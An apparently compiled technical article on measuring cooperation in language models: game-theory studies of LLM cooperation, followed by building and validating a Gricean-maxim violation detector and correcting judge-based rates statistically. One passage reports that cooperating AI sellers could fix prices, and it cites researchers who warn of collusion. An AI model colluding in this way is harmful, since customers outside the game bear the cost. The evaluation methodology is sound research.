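Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of those defectors, but in Affonso's games it cooperated in every first round and in 69.0% of rounds overall, so either result alone would be misleading. It's hard to say which difference between the studies mattered most, because Affonso's games lasted several rounds and also used a different prompt and different opponents.

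Contracts raise the cooperation rate by changing the payoffs. Suppose two players agree that anyone who defects must give the other 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, while cooperating earns 2 points whatever the partner does, so a purely selfish player should cooperate. A high rate under contracts mostly shows that the models can propose, accept and understand a sensible contract, not that they would give anything up for someone else.

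Reputation was much less effective than repetition, although in theory either can sustain full cooperation among selfish players. When partners changed every round, the models were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record yet. Also showing the models the records of past partners seems to have lowered cooperation further, though the difference in the prisoner's dilemma is small compared with the uncertainty.

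The cooperation rate also depends on how researchers average the rounds. In the repeated games, Tewolde and colleagues told models that another round would follow with 80% probability. They ran 15 rounds and gave each one 80% of the weight of the round before, to match the game they had described. About half the total weight falls on the first three rounds, so a model that defected only at the end would hardly lower its rate. In a plain average over ten rounds, a single defection at the end lowers the rate by 10 percentage points.

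The average cooperation rate also depends on the mix of models, even when the models themselves don't change. Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models earned more points. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose to about 98% in repeated games and 100% with contracts, but fell to zero in single games as users left GPT-4o.

### Fixed and changing partners

Gao and Raffo compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in an earlier experiment. The 92 people who kept the same partner cooperated in 56.1% of their moves, while the 96 whose partners changed cooperated in 28.5%. This makes sense, since a player can reward or punish a partner only if they meet again.

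The models did not follow this pattern. Phi Mini's rate rose from 28.0% with a fixed partner to 50.0% with changing partners, and Llama 3.1 8B also cooperated more when partners changed. Gemma 7B's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Qwen cooperated every time in both conditions. People were twice as cooperative as Phi with a fixed partner but much less cooperative than Phi with changing partners, so neither condition alone can show whether people or Phi cooperate more overall.

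The evidence for the models is thin, because each played only one run of 100 rounds per condition. An agent without memory simulated the "changing partners", and the prompt no longer included a history of play with a particular opponent. Either the loss of a fixed partner or the loss of that history could therefore have changed Phi's behaviour. The prompt also told the models that they were human decision-makers with limited ability to work out the best strategy, which may have affected their behaviour.

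### Advice in written scenarios

The disputes in which people might ask a chatbot for help are very different from a table of points. In the GPT-3 era, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) tried to close this gap by turning games into stories in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*. Some stories were prisoner's dilemmas, such as two companies deciding whether to share patents. Others involved deciding how to divide something with a person who must accept the split, whether to refuse a stingy offer, or how to punish someone who had broken an agreement. Paid crowdworkers wrote some of the stories and a language model wrote the rest.

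Writing stories with the right incentives proved difficult. Chan and colleagues rejected 34 of the 80 prisoner's dilemmas that crowdworkers wrote, and reviewers rejected 264 of the 400 that the model wrote. Chan and colleagues also checked the reviewers' work on 20 prisoner's dilemmas and disagreed with at least one answer in 85% of them. Many of the crowdworkers' stories described other games, including the stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best response to a partner who cooperates. Cooperating in a stag hunt therefore requires trust but no sacrifice. When games are presented as stories, someone has to judge which game each story describes, which is unnecessary when the payoffs are given as numbers.

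Free-text advice also needs interpretation. Chan and colleagues had text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model, advise a character in 12 of the human-written stories, three times each. Of the 36 first answers, 29 were cooperative and 4 were ambiguous because the model didn't recommend any one option. The cooperation rate is 81% with the ambiguous answers in the denominator and 91% without them.

The definition of cooperative advice matters even more. In the punishment stories, lenient and proportionate punishments both counted as cooperative, and the model recommended the lenient one in 7 of 9 cases. Chan and colleagues point out that such leniency may not deter people from doing harm. If only proportionate punishments had counted, cooperative answers would have fallen from 29 to 22, and the rate from 81% to 61%.

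In a separate multiple-choice test, telling the largest GPT-3 model to act as a game theorist significantly reduced its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but describing the situation as a single encounter or a repeated one made no significant difference. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested three years later responded strongly to actual repetition, so we can probably infer little about current systems from the older result.

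### Whether a higher rate is better

A player that always cooperates has a perfect cooperation rate but is easy to exploit. The next table shows a player's total points over ten rounds of the first prisoner's dilemma above, against three kinds of partner.

| Player's strategy | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays tit for tat | Partner always defects | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
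| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 30 | 9 | 70% |
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 10 | 0% |

Tit for tat never earns less than unconditional cooperation, although its cooperation rate is 30 points lower. Constant defection has the highest total here, but only because one of the three partners can be exploited. If most partners played tit for tat, constant defection would do worst. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest cooperation rate in Affonso's study, behaved much more like tit for tat than an unconditional cooperator, since it cooperated only 4.5% of the time after a defection. The two conditional rates are therefore more informative than the overall rate, and studies of repeated games should report both.

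In other results, cooperation looks more like a weakness. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude Sonnet 4.5 as sometimes overly nice under contracts. In the public goods game it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. These averages varied a lot between runs, so the size of Claude's loss is uncertain. In the advice test, text-davinci-003 often still recommended cooperation after Chan and colleagues told it that the other party was an enemy or couldn't be trusted, which could have badly hurt a person who followed the advice.

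Ranking models by wins has the opposite fault of favouring defectors, because a player that always defects can never finish with fewer points than its partner, even when both do badly. *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, an informal forum post about a tournament of more than 100 models, reports a correlation of less than 0.5 between defecting and winning, and one highly cooperative model finished in the top 15. Total points would be a better measure of how well a model looks after its user.

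Cooperation between players can also harm people outside the game. In another game that Tewolde and colleagues used, two sellers each choose a price between $2 and $5, and the one with the lower price wins more of the market. The most cooperative outcome is for both to charge $5. This would be price-fixing, which harms customers, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could encourage collusion. The customers' losses don't appear in the payoff table, so they don't affect the cooperation rate.

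## Building a violation detector and checking it against people

A program can score a game by searching a reply for one letter, but to score a conversation it has to classify the reply. One common way to do this is to train a classifier, usually a small language model that outputs scores instead of text, on labeled replies. Another is to describe a maxim in a prompt and have a general-purpose model judge whether the reply violates it. A classifier takes little compute to run and gives the same text the same score every time, but it learns whatever separates the labels in its training data, which may not be the maxim. A prompted judge needs no training data and can apply a new definition as soon as someone writes it, but small changes to the prompt can change its verdicts.

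### Inside a trained detector

GriceBench-Detector, the classifier that should flag "Yes." as too short, was built by a single developer, Pushkar27, who lists the accompanying 2026 paper as under review. The detector uses DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model with 184 million parameters, to convert text into numbers. Four small networks called heads, one for each maxim, turn those numbers into separate scores, so the detector can flag a single reply for breaking several maxims.

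Pushkar27 trained the detector on 4,012 examples. About 1,000 have gold labels, which are careful enough to serve as a standard. The other 3,000 or so have weak labels, which typically come from rules or programs rather than a person reading each reply. A classifier trained mostly on weak labels tends to learn the rules that produced them.

The training formula, focal loss, gives less weight to examples that the classifier already gets right. With Pushkar27's settings, the weight is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. An example with p = 0.9 gets 1/25 the weight of one with p = 0.5, so training concentrates on difficult cases. But examples with wrong labels also look difficult and get extra weight, which matters when three quarters of the labels are weak.

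The published code can score a long conversation without its reply. It joins the context, the evidence and the reply in that order, then cuts the text to 512 tokens. By default, this kind of software cuts from the end, so it removes the whole reply if the context is long enough. Shortening the context first avoids the problem.

### Perfect scores on injected violations

The 1,000 turns in Pushkar27's test came from Topical-Chat, a collection of conversations about general-knowledge topics, and were not in the training data. Half of them contained injected violations, which are faults that someone had deliberately added.

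| Maxim | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Quality | 0.866 | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.999 |
| Relation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Manner | 0.864 | 0.919 | 0.891 | 0.979 |

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen turn with a violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen turn without one. The average F1 is 0.955.

The detector may have reached its perfect score for Quantity by learning to estimate length. If the injected violations follow the documentation's limits of 8 and 38 words and the clean turns stay within them, a program that counted words would also score 1.000. Length is a poor measure of whether a reply gives enough information. A 20-word reply that left out the departure time someone asked for would pass a length check.

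GriceBench's length rule would count many good answers as violations. *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) gives an example from a game in which a GPT-4 agent helps a person reach a gem. Asked for "the red keys", the agent explains which two keys it will fetch and why. The lead author gave this reply full marks for relevance and clarity, but at 50 words it would break the rule. The limits may suit Topical-Chat, where people write short turns. Explanations and instructions from a chatbot often run well past 38 words, and a detector that had learned the rule exactly would flag all of those.

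Relation also has an AUC of 1.000, so every irrelevant turn in the test scored higher than every relevant one. Relevance can be hard to judge. In *Not What, But How*, the people who checked the judge's labels rejected more of them for Relation than for any other maxim. The GriceBench test probably contained only obvious violations, such as replies taken from a different conversation, but Pushkar27's documentation doesn't describe how the violations were injected.

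Two quick tests would help settle the matter. One is to run a word counter on the same turns and see whether it matches the detector on Quantity. The other is to delete the context and score the replies again. Nobody can judge relevance from a reply alone, so a detector that still separated the two groups would have learned traces of the editing.

For the Quality score, the detector treats a reply as a violation if it contradicts the evidence that comes with that turn. Ordinary chat has no such evidence, so the code leaves the field blank. Pushkar27 warns that the results can be sensitive to how the evidence is formatted and may vary in specialised subjects.

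Calculating the false-flag rate from precision and recall also requires the number of violations. If the 500 injected turns divide equally between the four maxims, the Quality head wrongly flags about 19 of the 875 turns that don't break Quality, and the Manner head about 18, so f is roughly 2% for each. If all 37 errors fell on different clean turns, 7% of the clean turns would fail, and a generator that wrote only clean turns would score 93%. An error of up to 7 points is large when the project reports a cooperative rate of 95.0% for its full pipeline.

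### What temperature scaling can change

Temperature scaling is a standard method for making a classifier's probabilities match real frequencies, so that about 80% of the replies with a probability of 0.8 are violations. It divides each score, z, by a positive number, T, called the temperature:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

A temperature below 1 moves probabilities away from 0.5, and one above 1 moves them closer to it. Developers normally choose the temperature by comparing probabilities with labels on examples held out of training. The probabilities will then match the labels only where violations are about as common as in those examples. If half of the examples are violations, the probabilities will be too high for a generator whose outputs rarely violate a maxim.

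Pushkar27 uses temperatures of 0.90 for Quantity, 0.75 for Relation, 0.55 for Quality and 0.45 for Manner. These settings don't remove any false positives, because no positive temperature can change a verdict at the detector's cutoff of 0.5. The documentation, however, describes 0.55 as conservative, with fewer false positives, and 0.45 as the most conservative.

Temperature does matter at other cutoffs. For a cutoff c, the detector flags a reply when

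z > T × ln(c / (1 − c))

At a cutoff of 0.7, the logarithm is about 0.85. The Manner head would flag scores above 0.85 with a temperature of 1, and scores above 0.38 with a temperature of 0.45. The lower temperature produces more flags, contrary to the documentation, which would be correct only for cutoffs below 0.5. A developer who wants fewer false flags has to raise the cutoff or retrain the detector, and raising the cutoff usually means missing more real violations.

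### Asking a model for a verdict

Prompts for judge models vary in how much guidance they include. *Not What, But How* gives Llama 3.1 8B a definition of one maxim at a time and no worked examples. Saad and colleagues give GPT-4 the rules of their game, two descriptions of the board, definitions of the maxims and 14 worked examples with reasoning.

*Amulet* (2025) has a judge decide which of two responses better satisfies each of twelve requirements that Miehling and colleagues drew from their extended list of maxims. Comparing responses needs no cutoff, but it can't give a cooperative rate, because the better response may still break the maxim, or both may keep it.

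In the test by Saad and colleagues, GPT-4 classified 55 instructions from a person to the agent. Twenty were clear, 5 left out something necessary (Quantity), 11 asked for something impossible (Quality), 6 had nothing to do with the task (Relation) and 13 were ambiguous (Manner). GPT-4 caught all 35 violations and put each under the right maxim. It also flagged 3 of the 20 clear instructions as incomplete, so its precision for Quantity was only 0.63.

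The game made the task unusually easy because the prompt included the contents of the board. A request for a green key, for example, is invalid if the board has no green key. A judge of ordinary conversation rarely has such a complete list of the facts. GPT-4 was also labeling instructions written for people to give, whereas measuring a cooperative rate requires labels for model outputs.

With only 55 instructions, the error rates are uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to 100% for violation recall and from 5% to 36% for the false-flag rate. If the false-flag rate were 36%, a speaker whose every instruction was clear would get a cooperative rate of 64%.

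The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the amount of help it gives. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation*, used the GPT-3.5-turbo evaluator that almost always reported violations where people mostly reported none. It reported violations more than 90% of the time even for ordinary baseline remarks. While developing the prompt, they noticed that asking the model whether to doubt an assumption, instead of whether it was true, affected how well its final answer matched its reasoning.

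The final prompt asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether "we" should doubt the assumption, while the 91 human participants decided whether the speaker had violated it. Someone can have reasons to doubt an assumption without concluding that it's false, so part of the gap may come from the difference between the questions. The model's age probably explains some of the rest. The result shows how badly a judge can fail, but it doesn't estimate how current judges perform.

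### Artificial and natural violations

The human answers in that study also show a problem with artificial test sets. Tsvilodub and colleagues designed remarks to give too little information, give too much, be irrelevant or be oddly worded. Participants found the fewest violations in the baseline remarks, as expected, but their answers otherwise showed no clear differences between the types. Using the designers' intentions as labels would therefore have marked many remarks as violations when most participants saw nothing wrong with them.

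One explanation is that these remarks were designed to carry an implied meaning. On Grice's account, they flout a maxim, and listeners who understand the implied meaning have little reason to call the speaker uncooperative. Anyone who injects faults into a test set should have people confirm that each one still looks like a fault in context.

Violations that models write can also differ from those that people write. *Evaluating VQA in Vision Language Models using Cooperative Principles* (Shah, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) studied questions about images, where either a crowdworker or a model had added an unnecessary detail to the question. The crowdworkers' additions averaged 2.1 words, and the models' averaged from 2.5 to 3.8, depending on the model. Four models, all now old, answered the questions, and all four were less accurate on yes-or-no questions when a model rather than a crowdworker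 had written the addition.

Shah and colleagues measured how well models answered the questions, not how well they spotted the violations, so the study can't show whether a detector would find model-written violations more easily than human-written ones. It does give a reason not to assume that a detector's recall on one kind will carry over to the other. Their claim that people need less effort to deal with model-written violations is weaker, because people took 74.2 seconds on average with the model-written versions and 73.4 seconds with the human-written ones.

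### Measuring agreement

Researchers often check a judge by calculating how often it agrees with people. Simple agreement can be misleading when violations are rare, because a judge that never flags anything agrees with people on 95% of replies if only 5% are violations. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

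A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the earlier invented example, careful readers found 20 violations in 100 outputs, the detector flagged 24, and they agreed on 88 outputs. Chance agreement would be 0.20 × 0.24 + 0.80 × 0.76, or about 0.66, so κ is 0.65.

But κ can't replace r and f, because it has the same weaknesses as F1 and precision. The alternative detector in that example has a κ of 0.63, almost the same as the first detector's, although its observed rate is 11 points lower. And on the better generator, with only 10 violations, the first detector's κ falls to 0.53 even though r and f don't change.

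Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, compared 11 models with human annotators on 20 datasets, a collection they call JUDGE-BENCH. GPT-4o had the highest average κ on yes-or-no and similar labels, at only 0.28, but its scores varied widely between datasets. It scored 0.84 on whether responses followed ordinary instructions and 0.72 on the factual consistency of summaries. On the summaries, individual people agreed with the pooled human judgement at 0.74.

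GPT-4o scored 0.05 on Topical-Chat, the source of GriceBench's test turns, while individual people scored 0.58. The judgements there were not about maxims, so the scores don't measure how well GPT-4o or people detect violations. But they show that a model that judges instructions well can be a very poor judge of conversation.

The best judge also depended on the property. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 came closest to people on verbosity, which resembles part of Quantity, while two Mixtral models did best on coherence. A single judge for all four maxims may therefore be a poor choice for some of them. Agreement was lower for machine-generated text than for human writing, which matters because a cooperative rate concerns machine-generated text. Asking the models to reason step by step, giving them examples and rephrasing the prompts brought no consistent improvement.

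Bavaresco and colleagues tested models that are all well behind current ones, but several 2026 studies have checked newer judges on related tasks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, used GPT-5.5 to label how 16 models refused harmful requests. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tested whether judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, could tell if a response broke a rubric on undesirable behaviour. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to classify what models do when a user disagrees, and *When Patients Cut In* (2026) used a judge to assess how medical chatbots handle interruptions.

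| Study | What the labels describe | κ, judge and people | κ, two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Features of refusals, on average | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether a response broke the rubric | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | What became of the disputed claim | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| *When Patients Cut In* | Whether a reply covered the required points | 0.93 | 0.83 |

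These results are much better than most in JUDGE-BENCH, and in two of the studies the judge agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. In *When Patients Cut In* the judge appears to do better than people, but the study compared it with labels that the annotators had settled by discussion. The study also had only 60 items per label, so the 95% interval around 0.93 runs from 0.83 to 1.00.

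The refusal study is the most useful guide to what a judge of maxims would find difficult. GPT-5.5 had a κ of about 0.93 for apologies and expressions of sympathy, which tend to have recognisable wording, but only 0.59 for suggestions that implied criticism of the user and 0.61 for whether a refusal had provided real help of another kind. Deciding whether a reply gives enough information is more like the last two judgements. The two human annotators agreed almost perfectly on these features, but they had co-written the study and refined the categories together over three rounds, so outsiders would probably agree less.

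A judge can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still give an unreliable rate. Two people may each flag 20 replies out of 100 but disagree on 10, because each flags five that the other passes. A judge may also disagree with each of them on about 10 replies but flag 28, because nearly all of its disagreements are replies that it flags and the person passes. The measured rate of cooperative replies would then fall from 80% to 72%.

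### Who checks the labels, and how

*Not What, But How* checks its judge, Llama, by having two human annotators mark each label Llama had assigned to 150 answers as correct or incorrect. This may overstate the judge's accuracy, because people who see a label first may accept it when they would not have chosen it themselves.

| Maxim | Labels the first annotator accepted | Labels the second annotator accepted | Agreement on accepted labels |
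|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 94% | 92% | 0.95 |
| Quantity | 71% | 82% | 0.90 |
| Relation | 51% | 73% | 0.80 |
| Manner | 71% | 84% | 0.89 |

The last column shows positive agreement, which counts the labels that both annotators accepted and ignores those that both rejected. It tends to be high when annotators accept most labels. Two annotators who accepted Quality labels at random, 94% and 92% of the time, would score about 0.93, so the reported 0.95 is hardly better than chance. The 0.80 for Relation is more meaningful, since random acceptance would give about 0.60.

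None of these figures separates missed violations from false flags. An acceptance rate of 71% for Quantity could mean that Llama flagged many good answers, passed many bad ones, or did some of both. The two kinds of error would move the observed rate in opposite directions. The annotators checked only answers written by Llama, although the study compares Llama with Gemma and Ministral.

It also matters who labels the examples. In *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens*, researchers marked about 40% of exchanges with Alexa as possible violations, but participants gave many of those exchanges the top rating of 5. The participants were rating the response in general, so they may have noticed the same faults and not minded them. Either way, a detector trained on the researchers' labels would report many problems that users didn't care about. Anyone who publishes a cooperative rate should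 state whose judgement the reference labels represent.

### A validation procedure

A reliable check of the detector starts with natural outputs from every model in the comparison, on the same kinds of prompts as the main study, because r and f can differ between models. For example, a detector with a 38-word limit will wrongly flag more good answers from a wordy model than from a terse one. Injected violations are still useful for finding blind spots, but their results should stay separate from those on natural outputs.

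Two people then label every reply, maxim by maxim. They need the full exchange and the written definitions, including the rule on flouting. They should not know which model wrote the reply, what the detector decided or what the other person chose. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* uses a fairly similar procedure. One expert labeled 320 responses, spread across models, tasks and subjects, and a second labeled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. They agreed on 77.5% of labels overall, with a κ of 0.58, but their κ for explicit apologies was 0.91.

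Because of such differences, researchers should publish the annotators' agreement on each maxim, calculated before the annotators discuss their labels. If they hardly agree on Manner, the definition needs more work, and a detector's score against either person's labels means little. The labels they settle on after discussion become the reference standard, which should exclude any replies used to write or adjust the detector's prompt. Li and colleagues, for instance, put 25 worked examples in their judge's prompt and kept all of them out of the 100 responses they used for validation.

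The next step is to calculate r and f, with confidence intervals, for each maxim and for the overall verdict, separately for each generator. The intervals are wide when the samples are small. In the invented example, where r was 80% and f was 10%, the 95% interval for r runs from 58% to 92% because there were only 20 violations. The interval for f runs from 5% to 19%. Estimating an r of 80% to within about 10 points takes roughly 60 real violations. If a generator breaks a maxim in one reply out of ten, someone has to label about 600 of its replies to find 60 violations.

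Researchers can find violations faster by labeling a larger share of the replies that the detector flagged, but they must then correct for the uneven sampling. For example, if a detector flags 240 of 1,000 replies and people label 120 from each group, they label half of the flagged replies but only about 16% of the unflagged ones.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 240 | 760 |
| Replies that people labeled | 120 | 120 |
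| Real violations among those | 80 | 6 |
| Estimated violations among all replies | 160 | 38 |

The estimate of r is 160 out of 198, or 81%, and f is 80 out of 802, or 10%. Using the labeled replies without scaling them up would give an r of 93% and an f of 26%, both much too high. The corrected r is still uncertain because the estimate of missed violations comes from only six replies. That alone means r could be anywhere from about 67% to 90%, so it's worth labeling more of the replies that passed.

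Researchers can use r and f to adjust an observed rate, but only for the detector and generators they tested. They need a new sample if they change the prompt or cutoff, update the judge model, or add another generator to the comparison.

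## Correcting a rate for the detector's errors

A researcher who knows r and f for a detector and a generator can calculate the true cooperative rate from the observed one in two lines of algebra. It's much harder to estimate r and f precisely enough and for the right model.

### The correction formula

An output can get the label "cooperative" in two ways. It may really be cooperative and escape a false flag, which is true of a share C(1 − f) of all outputs. Or it may be a violation that the detector misses, which is true of a share (1 − C)(1 − r). The observed rate is the sum of the two:

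R = C(1 − f) + (1 − C)(1 − r) = (1 − r) + C(r − f)

Solving for C gives the correction:

C = (R − 1 + r) / (r − f)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Here, a violation corresponds to the disease, r is the test's sensitivity, and 1 − f is its specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the same formula for language model judges.

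Suppose a detector flags 80% of uncooperative outputs (r) and 10% of cooperative ones (f), and it passes 83% of a generator's outputs. The corrected cooperative rate is (0.83 − 1 + 0.80) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.63 / 0.70, or 90%, so the observed rate was 7 points too low.

With this detector, the observed rate should lie between 20%, for a generator that always breaks a maxim, and 90%, for one that never does. An observed rate of 93% would give a corrected rate of 104%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that such an impossible result means the observed rate doesn't fit the assumed error rates. A small excess may be due to chance, but a large one suggests that r and f came from outputs unlike the ones being scored.

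Missed violations raise the observed rate and false flags lower it. These effects cancel when C equals (1 − r) / (1 − r + f), which is 67% for this detector. The observed rate is too low for generators with a true rate above 67% and too high for those below it. Differences between generators also shrink because the formula multiplies C by r − f, so a gap of 10 points between two true rates becomes a gap of 7 points between the observed rates.

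### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Running a detector on thousands of outputs costs little, so the observed rate can be very precise. The corrected rate also depends on r and f, which usually come from a few hundred human labels at most. If the detector labels n outputs, and people separately label a sample with v violations and g cooperative outputs, the standard error (SE) of the corrected rate is roughly:

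SE² = [R(1 − R)/n + (1 − C)² r(1 − r)/v + C² f(1 − f)/g] / (r − f)²

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. The earlier invented sample of 100 outputs had 20 violations and 80 cooperative outputs. If the detector also passes 76% of 10,000 new outputs from the same generator, the corrected rate is 80%, plus or minus 9.1 points. The uncorrected rate has a margin of only 0.8 points, but it is 4 points too low, so its interval does not contain the true rate.

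A worked example by Edwards and colleagues has the same problem. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study had found that the test detected 208 of 221 infections and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the true prevalence could plausibly be anything from zero to nearly 10%. About four fifths of the variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the validation study. Cooperative rates have the same weakness when violations are rare, because a small error in f matters much more than a small error in r.

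The simple interval also works badly in small samples. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the interval Rogan and Gladen proposed is known to perform poorly. Lee and colleagues use a later version that adds one success and one failure to the counts behind r and f. They estimate that about 200 human labels would give an interval less than 10 points wide in one setting, but the corrected rate there is zero, which cuts off the lower half of the interval. By their formula, the same judge and 200 labels would give an interval about 17 points wide if the observed rate were 70%.

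The correction fails when r equals f. The detector then flags violations and cooperative outputs at the same rate, so R is 1 − r whatever the true rate, and the formula divides by zero. When r is close to f, the formula magnifies errors. If r − f is 0.1, an error of 1 point in the observed rate becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected rate. The GPT-3.5-turbo evaluator that reported violations in over 90% of ordinary baseline remarks probably had this problem. If nearly all of those remarks were cooperative, r − f was at most about 0.1, even if the evaluator flagged every real violation.

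### Prediction-powered inference

In the example with 100 human labels, the corrected rate had a margin of 9.1 points, compared with 7.8 points for the human labels alone, so adding 10,000 automatic labels made the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a detector is equally accurate on violations and cooperative outputs, and the true rate is 90%, its accuracy has to be about 93% before the correction gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

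Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of the same labels. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the researcher measures how far the detector's rate is from the human rate on that sample. Subtracting this error from the detector's rate on all the outputs gives the estimate:

C = R(all) − [R(sample) − C(sample)]

Suppose the detector passes 76% of 10,000 outputs. In a random sample of 100 of them, it passes 78 and people judge 81 to be cooperative. The detector's rate was 3 points too low on the sample, so PPI adds 3 points to 76% and gets 79%. Subtracting 2 points from the human rate of 81% gives the same estimate, because the detector's results suggest that the sample was slightly more cooperative than the full set.

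How far it should come down depends on how good the detector is. A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ:

C = C(sample) + λ[R(all) − R(sample)]

With λ at 1, this is ordinary PPI. With λ at 0, the detector has no effect and the estimate is the human rate of 81%. The researcher chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. For the detector in this example, that is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 79.8%. The next table compares the methods when r is 80%, f is 10% and the true rate is 80%.

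| Method | Human labels | Automatic labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, uncorrected | 0 | 10,000 | ±0.8 points, around a rate 4 points too low |
| People only | 100 | 0 | ±7.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100 | 10,000 | ±9.1 points |
| PPI | 100 | 10,000 | ±6.8 points |
| PPI++ | 100 | 10,000 | ±5.9 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. PPI++ also works better with a poor detector, because the best weight approaches zero as r approaches f, and the estimate relies increasingly on the human labels.

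Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the benefit as an effective number of human labels:

effective labels = m / [1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)]

Here m is the number of human labels, N is the total number of outputs, and ρ is the correlation between the detector's labels and people's. In the example, ρ² is 0.43, so 100 human labels combined with the detector's labels give an estimate about as precise as 174 human labels would alone. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 (a κ of about 0.6 for yes-or-no labels) and not using a judge whose ρ² is below 0.2. He also recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or condition. That is a very low minimum for a cooperative rate, since 30 outputs from a generator with a true rate of 90% would contain about three violations.

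PPI assumes that the human-labeled outputs are a random sample of the outputs being scored. Suppose the true rate is 80%, but half the outputs in the validation set are violations. The detector with an r of 80% and an f of 10% would pass 55% of that set, 5 points too many, so PPI would lower the observed rate from 76% to 71%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator would still give 80%, because it takes only r and f from the validation set, and these don't depend on how common violations are. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. Researchers who choose to label more of the flagged outputs can also use PPI if they weight the sample to correct for the imbalance. But *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of these methods assume a sampling plan fixed in advance, so using earlier labels to choose what to label next requires a different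 version.

The labeled sample should exclude outputs used to adjust the judge's prompt. The judge will make fewer errors on those outputs than on the rest, so including them will make the correction too small.

### Why each model needs its own correction

If r and f depended only on the detector, a researcher could measure them once and then use the Rogan–Gladen estimator to correct every new model's rate without any more human labels. In arguing for the method, Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates are the same on the validation outputs as on the outputs it scores.

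Suppose two models both have a true rate of 85%, and the detector catches 90% of violations from each. It wrongly flags 2% of the first model's cooperative outputs and 10% of the second's.

| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
| False-flag rate | 2% | 10% | |
| Observed rate | 84.8% | 78.0% | 6.8 points |
| Corrected with model A's r and f | 85.0% | 77.3% | 7.7 points |
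| Corrected with each model's own r and f | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |

Applying the same correction to every model makes the false gap larger whenever the detector is imperfect, because the correction divides the observed gap by r − f, which is less than 1. A leaderboard corrected this way keeps the same ranking as long as r is greater than f.

When true rates are high, differences in f distort the observed rate more than equal differences in r. At a true rate of 85%, a difference of 8 points in f moves the observed rate by 6.8 points, while the same difference in r moves it by only 1.2 points. A study that checks only r, the share of violations its detector catches, could therefore miss the main source of error.

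*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large the problem can be with real judges. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. A judge saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. Because the benchmark has an answer key, Fiedler could compare every estimate with the true accuracy. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

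| | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −4.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 | −8.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| PPI++, separate labels, same total number | +14.9 | −0.9 |

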